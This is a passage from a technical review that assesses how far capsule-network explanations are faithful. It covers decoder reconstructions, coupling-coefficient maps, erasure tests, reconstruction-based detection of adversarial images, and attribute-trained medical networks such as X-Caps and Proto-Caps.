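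### A ranking of the letter B

Quetscher and colleagues show how the explanation works with eleven test images of B, ranked by the length of the B capsule from 0.95 down to 0.11. The network classified seven of them correctly. Under each image they print a reconstruction from the B capsule, one from the longest other capsule, and one from both together.

The images reconstructed from the B capsule become fainter as the capsule's vector gets shorter. They are also smoother than the originals and have fewer line breaks and extra serifs. Quetscher and colleagues infer that the network learns a generalised shape for each letter, possibly because its first two layers use large filters.

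The runner-up drawings are most useful for ambiguous letters, such as the image that could be an incomplete b or an h. Another such image has capsule lengths of 0.21 for B and 0.81 for H. Decoding both capsules shows the two possible readings. Quetscher and colleagues say that areas of a drawing cannot be transferred directly to the original image, but they indicate why a letter received a high score.

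Drawings from several capsules at once are harder to interpret. In an earlier master's thesis on 12 letters, *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding the Explainability of Search Engine Rankings*, Quetscher (2021) found no relation between length and similarity when the decoder received all the capsules. The drawings of different letters overlapped, and a detail missing from the correct letter's drawing sometimes came from another capsule. For one image of a K, the drawing from the C capsule had a serif-like line that the drawing from the K capsule lacked.

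### Turning an R into a K

Quetscher and colleagues also altered an R by hand, step by step, until it became a K. They ran all eleven versions through the network and decoded the capsules for both letters. The table gives the capsule lengths for seven of the versions.

| Version | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length for R | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
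| Length for K | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The capsule lengths change abruptly between the sixth and seventh versions, with R's falling from 0.91 to 0.32 and K's rising from 0.48 to 0.91. Quetscher and colleagues conclude that the top line of the letter was decisive for or against K, and that the loop had to be closed firmly enough for the network to detect an R. The capsule for R also lengthens between the fifth and sixth versions, although the letter is getting closer to a K, and they suspect this is because the sixth version happens to be closer to the network's generalised R.

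The thesis describes similar jumps for two other pairs of letters. When a C closed into an O, the capsule for C fell from 0.81 to 0.40 in one step and the capsule for O rose from 0.26 to 0.78. When the right-hand line of an N became short enough, the capsule for N fell from 0.91 to 0.47 and the capsule for A rose from 0.05 to 0.52. Quetscher suggests that the network relies more on the inverted V of an A than on its crossbar.

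These experiments are good evidence about which strokes matter, although they cover only a few letters and a hand-made alteration can change several features at once. The evidence comes from editing the input and measuring the capsule lengths, so it would be just as strong if the network had no decoder. The drawings only illustrate the change from one letter to the other.

### The argument from a shared vector

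Quetscher and colleagues argue that these explanations are more trustworthy than post-hoc ones because the same capsules produce both the prediction and the reconstructed image.

This is an advantage because the decoder can use only the information about the image that the class capsule has recorded. However, the prediction depends only on the length of the capsule's vector, while the reconstruction also depends on its direction, so a feature visible in the reconstruction may have had no effect on the prediction.

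In the thesis, Quetscher considers the objection that the network might not use the features the decoder draws, and replies that the decoder could restore them only if they had survived two convolutional layers and the capsule layer. That shows that the capsule stores the features, but not that they affected the capsule's length. Quetscher also concedes that the drawings do not give the reasons for the decision, because it remains unclear why the network interpreted particular fragments as a different letter.

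### Why longer capsules might draw better anyway

The correlation between length and similarity may arise partly because a shorter vector gives the decoder smaller inputs. This can make the reconstructed image fainter even if the vector's direction, and so the relative size of its coordinates, stays the same.

The decoder has two hidden layers and an output layer that keeps each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. If the hidden layers had no biases, the brightness of a pixel for a vector of length v in a fixed direction would be exactly

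brightness = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + g · v))

where b is the output layer's bias for that pixel and g depends on the direction. Suppose b is −4 and g is 8 for a pixel in the middle of a stroke. The brightness is then 0.96 at a length of 0.9, 0.50 at a length of 0.5 and 0.08 at a length of 0.2. The stroke almost disappears, although the vector still points in the same direction. Real decoders do have biases, so the formula is only an approximation for them.

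A fainter drawing also scores lower on structural similarity. If a drawing is a perfect copy of the original but k times as bright, the index is approximately

(2k / (1 + k²))²

This gives a similarity of 0.64 at half brightness and 0.15 at one-fifth brightness, even though every stroke has the right shape and position. The average over the whole image would fall less, because the blank areas still match. Capsule length and similarity could therefore be correlated even if short capsules recorded the letter as accurately as long ones.

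Unusual handwriting could have the same effect. A strangely shaped B may produce a short capsule and be difficult for the decoder to draw, since the decoder was trained on few such shapes. The similarity would then fall along with the length, but the drawing would not show what shortened the capsule.

However, the clarity of a drawing does not depend only on the capsule's length. In the thesis, a capsule of length 0.38 gave a much clearer drawing than one of length 0.51. To separate the effect of length from that of direction, an experimenter could rescale every vector to a length of 0.9 before decoding it. If the drawings from originally short capsules were still worse, those capsules would contain a less accurate record of the letter. Quetscher and colleagues do not report this control.

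### Strokes that the decoder fills in

The decoder trains only on capsules of the correct class, so it is not trained to decode a runner-up, such as the H capsule of an image of a B. During training, its inputs for H only ever had to produce Hs, so the decoder itself may be responsible for much of an h-shaped drawing.

Quetscher and colleagues observe that the decoder restores missing parts of letters, and they suggest that this might help with partly hidden ones. But a restored stroke was not in the image, so it cannot have been part of the evidence for the classification. When the decoder draws the b with the missing piece as a complete b, a user might think that the network found a complete b in the image, even though the gap is what made the letter ambiguous.

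The decoder does not draw a convincing character from every capsule, though. Sabour and colleagues decoded capsules for digits that were absent from images of two overlapping digits. The decoder could not draw a 7 when the image showed a 5 and a 0, or a 0 when it showed an 8 and a 1, although the 8 contains a loop. They take this as a sign that the network does not simply find the best fit for every digit, including absent ones.

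The failed drawings for absent digits are some evidence that the drawings depend on the image. But the margin loss shortens the capsules of absent digits, and short vectors could produce poor drawings simply because they are short. In that case, the failed drawings would give the user no information beyond the capsule lengths.

### The sneaker capsule

A direct test would determine, without using the decoder, what activates a capsule, and compare the result with the image the decoder produces. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez ran such a test on Fashion-MNIST in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018, revised 2019). Their network used a new routing procedure, and they trained it on deliberately altered images so that its capsules would respond to features people can recognise.

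To find out what activates a capsule, they started with an image of random pixels and measured

(v − 1)² + λ · (sum of pixel brightnesses)

where v is the capsule's length and λ is a very small number. The first term falls as the capsule approaches its maximum length. The second keeps pixels dark unless they help to activate the capsule, though class capsules turned out not to need it. At each of 1,000 steps, the procedure changed every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that reduced the total. Peer and colleagues repeated this from 60 random starting images and averaged the five best results. If a capsule responded to several different things, the average would look blurred.

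After 5,000 training steps, all the class capsules except those for shirts and sneakers gave recognisable pictures of clothing. The network had not yet learned to recognise shirts at all, but it correctly classified 760 of 989 sneakers. After 15,000 steps, the shirt capsule also gave a recognisable picture, but the sneaker capsule still did not.

Peer and colleagues conclude that the sneaker capsule had become a "none-of-the-above" class, active for arbitrary inputs. This can work well on a dataset with only ten kinds of item, because an image that matches none of the other nine is probably a sneaker. The network therefore does not need to learn what sneakers look like.

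They then gave the network the unrecognisable image they had generated for the sneaker capsule, and the decoder drew a sneaker. In training, the decoder had received the sneaker capsule only for images of sneakers, so drawing a sneaker was the best way to reduce the reconstruction loss, whatever had activated the capsule. A user would have taken the drawing as proof that the network had found a sneaker.

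The finding concerns one class in a modified network and depends on an interpretation of generated images. The sneaker capsule reached a length of only 0.59 on its generated image, the lowest of the ten, so the search may have missed a better image. Even so, the experiment shows that a decoder can produce a clear picture of a class member from an image that contains nothing recognisable as that class.

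The result was even more extreme in a network that used the standard routing procedure, where images with only isolated bright pixels drove all ten class capsules to a length of 0.99. These artificial images do not show which features the network uses on real clothes, but they do show that a class capsule can be very long even when no object is visible.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Even if a reconstructed image does not explain a prediction, it can be a useful warning when it matches the original poorly. This is mainly used to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

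Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, proposed detecting manipulated images by reconstructing an image from the winning capsule and measuring its distance from the input. They set the threshold so that 5% of genuine images would cause a false alarm. In their examples, a 6 and a 9 were altered so that the network classified both as a 1. The altered digits still looked like a 6 and a 9 to a person, but their reconstructions looked more like a 1, and this discrepancy reveals the manipulation.

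Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the method at the same false-alarm rate in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). The table gives their results for two standard attacks, which use full access to the capsule network's weights to try to make it predict a chosen wrong class. The table counts an attack as undetected only if it also succeeds.

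| Dataset | Projected gradient descent: successful | Undetected | Carlini-Wagner: successful | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55% | 10% | 100% | 26% |
| SVHN | 84% | 46% | 100% | 90% |

The check works very well on MNIST but hardly at all against the Carlini-Wagner attack on images of house numbers. Qin and colleagues explain that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poorer measure of visual similarity when the images are in colour. They also expect problems with photographs of several objects, because the decoder would have to reconstruct the whole scene from one object's capsule.

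A convolutional network with a similar decoder did worse in most of these tests. Its undetected rates for projected gradient descent were 0%, 28% and 90% on the three datasets.

The check also detects ordinary image damage. When Qin and colleagues tested the capsule network on MNIST digits with altered contrast, it misclassified 92% of them, but the check caught every error. However, an attacker who knows about the check can create images that evade it.

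The decoder tends to draw typical members of a class, which makes it unreliable as an explanation but useful for flagging doubtful predictions. If it reproduced every input perfectly, there would be no discrepancy between input and reconstruction to measure. A large discrepancy is a reason to distrust the prediction, but it doesn't identify what caused it. Nor does a small discrepancy show that the visible features of the drawing were the reasons for the classification.

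Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) added two further checks in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. One flags the input if a losing capsule's reconstruction is closer to it than the winning capsule's. The other runs the winning capsule's reconstruction back through the network and flags the input if the predicted class changes. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the three checks together let only 4.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed undetected.

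In one of their examples, the network classified an altered image of a 4 as a 3. When they decoded the winning capsule, the one for 3, the network classified the reconstructed image as a 4. The prediction and the reconstruction contradicted each other, although both depended on the same capsule. However, the decoder also receives capsules meant for the background. In the version for house numbers, these supply 60 values and the winning class capsule only four, so the shape of the 4 may have reached the reconstruction through the background capsules.

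Contradictions also occurred on unaltered images. Without extra training, the network classified its reconstructions of 33.46% of CIFAR-10 test photographs differently from the photographs themselves. Some of these differences may reflect blurry reconstructions. Qin and colleagues reduced the problem with an additional loss that penalises the network when the two classifications differ. This makes the check usable, but it also trains the reconstruction to agree with the prediction, so agreement is weaker evidence that the reconstruction shows what the network detected in the photograph.

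## Tracing a class capsule back to parts of the image

The class capsule's length, coordinates and decoded drawing describe the capsule as a whole and don't show where in the image the evidence is. A user can look for that evidence with the coupling coefficients, which weight the votes that the primary capsules send to each class. Each primary capsule in the 2017 network covers a known window of the image, so colouring the windows by their coupling to the winning class produces a map that appears to show which parts of the image led to the classification.

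### The relevance path

Shahroudnejad and colleagues argued for reading couplings this way in 2018. They reasoned that squashing shrinks the vectors of unrelated capsules with each round of routing, so that their couplings approach zero while those of the responsible capsules grow. The remaining links form a "relevance path" from the class back to its parts. Post-hoc methods have to build such a path by working backwards from the output, but Shahroudnejad and colleagues argued that routing in a capsule network already builds it during classification.

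In one example, a network rejects a face whose parts are all present but do not fit together. Five capsules detect the facial parts, and each records its part's shift, scale, rotation and deformation. By tracing the class capsule back to these five, a user could see both that the network found the parts and why it rejected the face.

This would be an unusually good explanation, but the face is an illustration, not the output of a trained network. Shahroudnejad and colleagues did not test the path in their experiments on MNIST.

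They also say that the couplings to one class capsule sum to 1 over all the primary capsules, whereas Mitterreiter and colleagues and Gu and colleagues have each primary capsule's couplings sum to 1 over the classes, as in the 2017 network. This difference changes how to read the map. Under the first rule, a coupling of 0.3 would mean that a part accounted for 30% of the total weight for the class. Under the second, it means that the part sent the class 30% of its own output, which may be large or small.

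### High coupling, little support

Suppose the network classifies a digit as a 3, with 5 as the runner-up. The capsule for 3 has a length of 0.8 after the first round of routing and 0.9 after the second, while the capsule for 5 has a length of 0.7 and then 0.6. Neither vector changes direction. The table tracks three primary capsules whose votes for the other eight classes show no agreement with those classes' capsules. In the table, a vote's strength is its length along the class vector, and its contribution is that strength times the coupling.

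| Primary capsule | Vote for 3 | Vote for 5 | Coupling to 3 | Contribution to 3 | Contribution to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0 |

A map of the couplings would colour capsules A and B almost identically. But B supports the 5 more than the 3, so the network classified the image as a 3 despite B. Capsule C has less than half of B's coupling, yet it supports the 3 slightly more than the 5.

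A capsule can be strongly coupled even to a class that is absent according to the network's output. Peer and colleagues, in the study that found the sneaker capsule, point out that routing adds the dot product of the vote and the class vector to each link's score, and that nothing limits the length of a vote. If a class capsule has length 0.1, which counts as absent under the margin loss, and a vote in the same direction has length 20, their dot product is 2. This raises the coupling from 0.10 to 0.45 in one round if the voting capsule's other scores are zero.

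### How decisive the couplings are

For the couplings to pick out a path, each lower capsule has to prefer one parent clearly. Peer and colleagues measured this preference with what they call the T-score. It compares the entropy of a capsule's couplings, a measure of how evenly they are spread, with the largest entropy possible:

T = 1 − (average entropy of the couplings) / log J

where J is the number of capsules in the layer above. The score is 0 when every capsule divides its output evenly and 1 when every capsule sends everything to a single parent.

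They added a hidden layer of 32 capsules to the 2017 design and compared that design's routing with EM routing and with their own procedure. Their procedure scores agreement by distance instead of the scalar product and prevents a vote from being longer than the capsule that produces it. We calculated the last column of the table from the MNIST score. It gives the largest coupling that would produce that score if there were ten parents and the other nine shared the remaining coupling equally.

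| Routing | T-score, MNIST | T-score, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Equivalent largest coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 routing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99.12% | 0.20 |
| EM routing | 0.31 | 0.24 | 98.58% | 0.59 |
| Peer and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.48 | 98.91% | 0.72 |

The relevance path requires irrelevant couplings to approach zero, but the 2017 routing leaves the couplings barely distinguishable from an even split. However, the score is an average, so it could hide a few decisive capsules among many whose couplings are nearly even, as Yang and Wang found on CIFAR-10.

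Accuracy has little relation to the T-score. The network with the least tree-like couplings was the most accurate of the three on MNIST, so it evidently did not need a clear path to recognise digits. More decisive routing makes a sharper map, but the T-score does not measure whether the map highlights the right capsules.

### The missing parse tree

The idea behind the relevance path is older than the 2017 network. In 1999, Hinton and others proposed that a network could divide an image into objects and parts, much as linguists use a parse tree to divide a sentence into phrases and then words. In a capsule network, the capsules would be the nodes of the tree and the couplings its branches. The branches would have to change with the image. The same vertical stroke can belong to a 4 in one image and a 9 in another, so its capsule should connect to a different parent in each.

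Mitterreiter and colleagues tested whether this happens. For each coupling, they calculated the standard deviation over many images and divided it by the value for an ideal router, which always routes fully to one parent and uses all the parents equally often. The resulting rate is 1 for ideal routing and 0 if the couplings never change. Multiplying the rate by the number of available parents gives an effective number of parents.

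The experiment used ten networks, each with five layers of capsules, trained on MNIST digits placed at random positions. The networks were then evaluated on AffNIST, which contains rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted versions of the digits.

| Routing step | Parents still in use | Rate | Effective number of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
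| Layer 3 to 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Layer 4 to class capsules | 10 of 10 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

In the middle of the network, a capsule has fewer than two effective parents, so its route is mostly fixed regardless of the image. Many of the possible parents are also dead, meaning their length stays near zero for every image. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the correction to a capsule's matrices shrinks with the capsule's length, and the correction to the capsule shrinks with its matrices. Once both are small, they stay small.

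Routing varies more in the last step, which they attribute to the classification loss acting directly on the class capsules. The 2017 network has only this step. But the amount of variation depends on the images, and their best network with a single routing step had a rate of 0.31 on AffNIST and only 0.06 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, couplings average 0.10, and a rate of 0.06 means that a coupling typically deviates from its own mean by about 0.02. A map of the couplings on CIFAR-10 would therefore look much the same for a photograph of a ship as for one of a frog.

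They also found that the primary capsules in the five-layer networks were active for every image, with an average length of 0.95. A capsule that represents a part should be short when the part is missing, so the activity of these capsules does not indicate that a part is present.

These networks differ from the 2017 design in ways that limit the comparison. They had only 16 primary capsules, and Mitterreiter and colleagues chose the preceding layers so that each capsule received input from the entire image. Such capsules can't be traced back to a particular part of the image, and it is less surprising that they respond to every image.

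Mitterreiter and colleagues ran one test on the original architecture. The more strongly they transformed the digits, the less the lengths of its primary capsules corresponded to their lengths for the untransformed digits. They treat this as evidence against the parse tree, because its nodes should not depend on viewpoint. But some change is expected in a capsule with a small window, since shifting a digit can move a stroke out of the window. Their measurements of the couplings are stronger evidence against a parse tree than this test.

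### Networks without routing

If couplings explained a classification, removing them should make the network classify less well. Gu and colleagues compared networks with and without routing. Without routing, every vote has the same weight, as if all the couplings stayed at their starting value. The first row of the table is a result they cite from an earlier paper by Gu and Tresp. In the second row, all the primary capsules share their matrices.

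| Test | With routing | Without routing |
|---|---|---|
| AffNIST, 2017 design | 79% | 81.81% |
| AffNIST, shared matrices | 90.07% | 93.55% |
| Two overlapping digits | 93.26% | 90.07% |

For single digits, removing routing did not hurt performance, and it improved accuracy on transformed images. For overlapping digits, it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Gu and colleagues explain that weighting the votes gives the network more modelling capacity, which this harder task needs.

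Mitterreiter and colleagues found a similar split. Their 21 best networks for AffNIST all did better with equal weights, typically by three to six percentage points. They state that equal weights also improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the results in their appendix contradict this. Of the 21 networks listed there, 19 did worse with equal weights and two did equally well. Three of the deeper networks fell to between 13% and 21% accuracy.

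A network with equal couplings would produce a blank map, yet it can classify single digits at least as well as one with routing. A network trained with routing may still have learned to depend on its couplings, however. An experimenter could test this by setting all the couplings in such a network to 0.10 and counting how many predictions change.

Overlapping digits may be the best case for reading the couplings, because the network has to divide the strokes between two classes. A user who asks which strokes went to the 5 and which to the 0 is asking how output was divided, which is what the couplings record.

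### Keeping only the path

Tawalbeh and Oramas came closest to the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. They set most of a network's units to zero, kept only those on the supposed path, and measured how well the network still classified images. In the first convolutional layer, they kept the 35 filters with the highest average response. Between the primary and class capsules, they kept the ten units with the highest couplings, after trying different numbers on validation images.

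The units were selected by either a forward or a backward path. The forward path uses the highest couplings to any class. The backward path starts from the predicted class and uses only the couplings to that class, so it corresponds to the map a user would see. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Dataset | 2017 routing: full | Forward path | Backward path | EM routing: full | Forward path | Backward path |
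|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 91.0% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 92.0% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 72.2% | 65.0% | 71.2% |

The forward path keeps most of the accuracy on the first three datasets. The backward path does worse, losing 20.6 percentage points on MNIST. This is a warning, because if the highest couplings to a class mark the parts that support it, keeping only those parts should remove support for rival classes and make the original answer easier to reach.

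EM routing did much better, losing at most 1.3 points on the first three datasets. This fits the T-scores of Peer and colleagues, in which EM routing was far more decisive, although the two studies used different networks.

Some evidence also suggests that the selected units are related to how the digits look. With the 2017 routing, 1 and 7 shared four of their ten units and 3 and 5 shared three, while 0 and 9 shared only one. When Tawalbeh and Oramas decoded house numbers from the selected units alone, fragments of the neighbouring digits tended to disappear from the drawing. The drawings are weaker evidence than the shared units because the decoder tends to draw typical digits anyway.

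High accuracy with only the path kept is not enough to show that the couplings identify the right units. The network may have so many redundant capsules that almost any selection would give high accuracy, and Tawalbeh and Oramas do not report a comparison with randomly chosen units. The reverse erasure test, which deletes the path and keeps the rest, would show whether the path is necessary as well as sufficient.

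Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, ran a similar experiment on a deeper network with EM routing, trained on MNIST. They averaged each coupling over the training images and ranked a capsule higher the more its average couplings differed between parents, since an even split suggests that the capsule doesn't favor any parent. They then masked the lowest-ranked 14%, 42% and 58% of the capsules feeding the three routing steps. Masking at a single step reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, while masking at all three reduced it from 97% to 91%.

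Bondarenko and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the capsules' activation probabilities and found none. In the layers before the class capsules, the average activations were nearly the same for every digit. The couplings were more informative, and the researchers call them a good first step towards an explanation method. They describe the study as preliminary. Their ranking applies to the whole dataset, so it identifies capsules the network can generally do without, but not the strokes that led the network to classify a particular image as a 7.

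### The rise on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results with the 2017 routing are the hardest to accept as evidence of faithfulness, even though they look like the best in the table. The full network misclassified 15.7% of the test images, or about 1,570 of 10,000, while the reduced network on the backward path misclassified only about ten. The two networks must therefore have given different answers on at least 1,560 images.

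A faithful subset should reproduce the network's classifications, including its mistakes. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, the parts on the path should be the ones that led it to "dog". Parts that lead to "cat" may be better evidence about the animal, but they don't explain the network's output. The share of images on which the full and reduced networks agree would therefore be a better measure than accuracy, which credits the reduced network for correct labels even where the full network was wrong. On CIFAR-10, that share can't exceed 84.4%.

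Removing units can improve a classifier if they carry noise. Yang and Wang gained almost two points of accuracy on the same dataset by suppressing weak capsules. But a gain of more than 15 points, to nearly perfect accuracy, needs another explanation, especially since the network with EM routing lost accuracy when reduced in the same way. The full network was also 9.3 points more accurate on the validation images than on the test images, and this gap nearly disappeared on the path.

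Information about the correct label may have entered the test. It cannot have come from the predicted label, which the backward path uses, because that label is wrong for the images that the path corrected. The forward path does not use the predicted label, and its accuracy rose almost as much.

A more likely source of the rise in accuracy is the selection of units by class. Tawalbeh and Oramas identified a set of units for each class and also measured accuracy class by class. If they ran the photographs of cats through the units selected for cats, the choice of units would reveal the answer, and the reduced network could classify the photographs as cats with little regard to their content. They note the rise without explaining it, so this remains a suspicion. Running every image through the same procedure, without using its label, would settle the question. Until then, the CIFAR-10 figures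 should not count as evidence for the path.

### Overlap between part and whole

Tawalbeh and Oramas also asked whether the image regions for the parts lie inside the region for the whole. They passed the signal from one primary unit at a time through the network and used gradients to map the pixels to which the resulting prediction was most sensitive. They made a similar map for the class capsule and kept only the pixels above a threshold. The overlap score is the share of the unit's map that falls inside the remaining region.

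| Dataset | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | 200 units combined, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| SVHN | 60% | 26% | 6% | 25% |
| CelebA | 44% | 18% | 4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 33% | 5% | 24% |

These scores are for the 2017 routing, and most were lower with EM routing. Tawalbeh and Oramas take the scores as a sign that capsule networks may not encode relations between parts and wholes as explicitly as the literature usually claims.

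They caution that both maps are sparse, often just scattered pixels, and that overlap measures of this kind favour smooth, continuous maps. Two sparse maps of the same stroke can share almost no pixels. The scores also depend heavily on the threshold, as the CIFAR-10 row shows.

A low score is also hard to interpret because the score expected by chance depends on the size of the class region. If a unit's map were spread evenly over the image, its score would equal the share of the image that the region covers. A score of 12% is therefore no better than chance if the region covers 12% of the image, but six times the chance level if it covers 2%. Without the region sizes, the scores can't show whether or not parts and wholes are related.

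### A dataset with known parts

All these tests are limited by the lack of labelled parts. MNIST, for example, does not record where one stroke of a 5 ends and the next begins, so there is no correct answer to check a traced path against.

In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) constructed a dataset in which the exact parts of every image are known. A program draws each image from straight lines, which form ten types of character, which in turn form ten types of word. Six numbers describe each line completely: the coordinates of its two ends, its thickness and its brightness. Each task has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

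Because the parts were known, Levi and van der Wilk could split recognition into two stages, finding the parts in the image and inferring the whole from them. They first trained the 2017 capsule network and a small modern convolutional network to classify characters directly from images. With few training examples, the capsule network was much less accurate than the convolutional network.

Levi and van der Wilk then trained another convolutional network to predict the lines in an image and used its internal activations, in place of the image, as input to new versions of both classifiers. Both learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well. Because the capsule network gained more from receiving the parts, they conclude that its bottleneck is finding parts in images. Its routing gave it no special advantage in assembling the parts, since it did no better than the convolutional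 network once both had them.

In a further experiment, Levi and van der Wilk gave several kinds of network the exact lines of one to three characters, in random order, and asked for the type and pose of the character to which each line belonged. The best was a transformer with self-attention, which lets each line's representation draw on those of all the other lines. With two or more layers of self-attention, its error was less than a tenth that of any alternative they tried. With one layer it had no such advantage, and doubling the width made little difference. Networks can evidently learn to assemble parts into wholes, but Levi and van der Wilk did not include the capsule network in this comparison.

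The bottleneck matters for explanations because, if the primary capsules do not represent parts, a coupling leads back to a window of pixels rather than to a stroke or a crossbar. The evidence for the bottleneck is indirect, since Levi and van der Wilk inferred it from accuracy and did not inspect the primary capsules. They also used a public implementation of the capsule network with its default settings, on images much larger than MNIST digits.

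### What a coupling coefficient can be taken to show

A coupling accurately shows how routing divided one primary capsule's output among the classes for one image, which may interest a user when the same strokes could belong to several objects. It does not establish that the capsule detected a part, that the part favoured the predicted class over the other classes, or that the prediction would have changed without it.

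The contributions in the example of the 3 and the 5 come closer to explaining why the network chose one class over the other. A class's contributions add up to the length of its vector before squashing, so subtracting a capsule's contribution to the runner-up from its contribution to the winner gives that capsule's share of the winning margin. A map of these differences would use the quantities that decided the class, and the network already computes everything needed to make it.

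Even this map would not predict what happens when part of the image is removed. Removing a stroke changes the class vectors, and routing then recalculates the couplings of all the remaining capsules. In the 2017 network, the windows also overlap so much that a single stroke affects many primary capsules.

SynDaCaTE would be good for testing this. An experimenter could draw a character, redraw it with one line missing, and record how much the winning capsule's lead shrinks. Because the program redraws the whole image, removing a line would leave no unnatural gap or smear. Repeating this for every line would rank the parts by their effect on the decision. If the couplings reproduced that ranking better than random weights did, that would be some evidence that they show which parts mattered. But Peer and colleagues measured near-even couplings, so the map of contributions would probably match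 the ranking better.

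## Capsules trained on named attributes and prototypes

With iCaps, researchers had to work out what the concepts meant after training, and the one they named "beard" did not always correspond to beards. Other researchers name the concepts before training. They train each capsule to reproduce the scores that experts gave the images for one visible attribute.

Expert labels define what a capsule is supposed to represent, but they do not establish whether the attribute scores are correct, whether the diagnosis depends on them, or whether a capsule also encodes information other than the attribute it is named for. Published accuracy figures measure only whether the scores are correct.

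### X-Caps

*Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) introduced the approach with X-Caps, a network that rates the malignancy of lung nodules on CT scans. Radiologists had scored the nodules from 1 to 5 for malignancy and for visual attributes. X-Caps uses six of these attributes, including roundness and spiculation (how spiky the nodule's edge is).

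X-Caps replaces the class capsules with one capsule of 16 numbers for each attribute. Training pushes each capsule's length towards the average score that radiologists gave that attribute. A nodule can be both round and solid, so the attributes should not compete for the primary capsules' output. LaLonde and colleagues therefore calculate each coupling separately, so a primary capsule's couplings need not sum to 1. With the standard couplings, accuracy on malignancy fell from 86.4% to 80.7%.

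A final layer computes the malignancy rating from all six capsule vectors. LaLonde and colleagues say that the layer's weights show exactly how much each attribute contributed to a particular nodule's diagnosis. The weights do show this for each capsule, but not for its attribute score, because the score is only the vector's length and the final layer uses all 16 of the vector's coordinates.

Suppose the spiculation capsule had two coordinates and the final layer's weights for "highly suspicious" were 2 and −1. The vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) would both give a spiculation score of 0.6, but the first would add 1.2 to the "highly suspicious" output and the second would subtract 0.6 from it. A radiologist who saw only the spiculation scores could not tell whether the capsule had raised or lowered that output.

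To check the attributes, LaLonde and colleagues compared the scores with the radiologists' scores, and varied the capsules' coordinates to see how the redrawn nodules changed. They did not test whether removing an attribute changed the diagnosis.

### Proto-Caps

In *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), Gallée, Beer and Götz introduced Proto-Caps, which extends X-Caps to eight attributes and adds prototypes, stored examples of what each attribute score looks like. Gallée et al. (2025) analysed Proto-Caps in more detail.

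In the 2025 version, each attribute still has a capsule of 16 numbers, but a separate linear layer computes the score from them during training, so the capsule's length no longer represents the score. Each possible score has 16 prototype vectors. Training pulls a nodule's capsule towards the nearest prototype with the correct score and away from prototypes with other scores.

When Proto-Caps classifies a new nodule, it finds the prototype closest to each capsule and takes that prototype's score as the attribute score. It then computes the malignancy rating from the eight chosen prototype vectors, without using the original capsules. The diagnosis therefore depends only on which eight prototypes the network chose. This ties the explanation to the decision much more tightly than in X-Caps.

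Two nodules with identical attribute scores can still get different diagnoses, because prototypes with the same score can have different vectors. The user also sees the training image closest to the prototype vector, but that image's own vector may differ from the one used in the calculation. Gallée et al. tried replacing each prototype vector with the vector of its image, which removes this difference. Accuracy on malignancy was 93.3%, compared with 93.1% for the version without the replacement, which they still recommend.

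The table compares the two networks on the same collection of scans, although the researchers prepared the images somewhat differently for each. In both papers, a prediction counts as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' score. This is lenient on a five-point scale, because always answering 3 would be correct for every nodule rated between 2 and 4.

| Predicted score | X-Caps | Proto-Caps (2025) |
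|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Sphericity | 85.4% | 92.5% |
| Sharpness of the margin | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Lobulation | 70.7% | 88.3% |
| Spiculation | 75.2% | 89.0% |
| Texture | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Internal structure | Not predicted | 99.4% |
| Calcification | Not predicted | 96.9% |
| Malignancy | 86.4% | 93.1% |

Gallée et al. also trained Proto-Caps without attribute labels, and it still predicted malignancy with 92.4% accuracy. The capsules can evidently support an accurate diagnosis without representing the named attributes, so the labelled version's accuracy is not evidence that it relies on them.

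Gallée et al. ran two tests of faithfulness. In one, they predicted whether the malignancy rating was correct from whether the attribute scores were correct, and were right 94.1% of the time. They describe this as a strong relationship, but the malignancy rating is correct for 93.1% of nodules, so always predicting "correct" would do almost as well. Even a strong relationship could have another cause, such as blurred scans that lead to errors in both the attribute scores and the malignancy rating.

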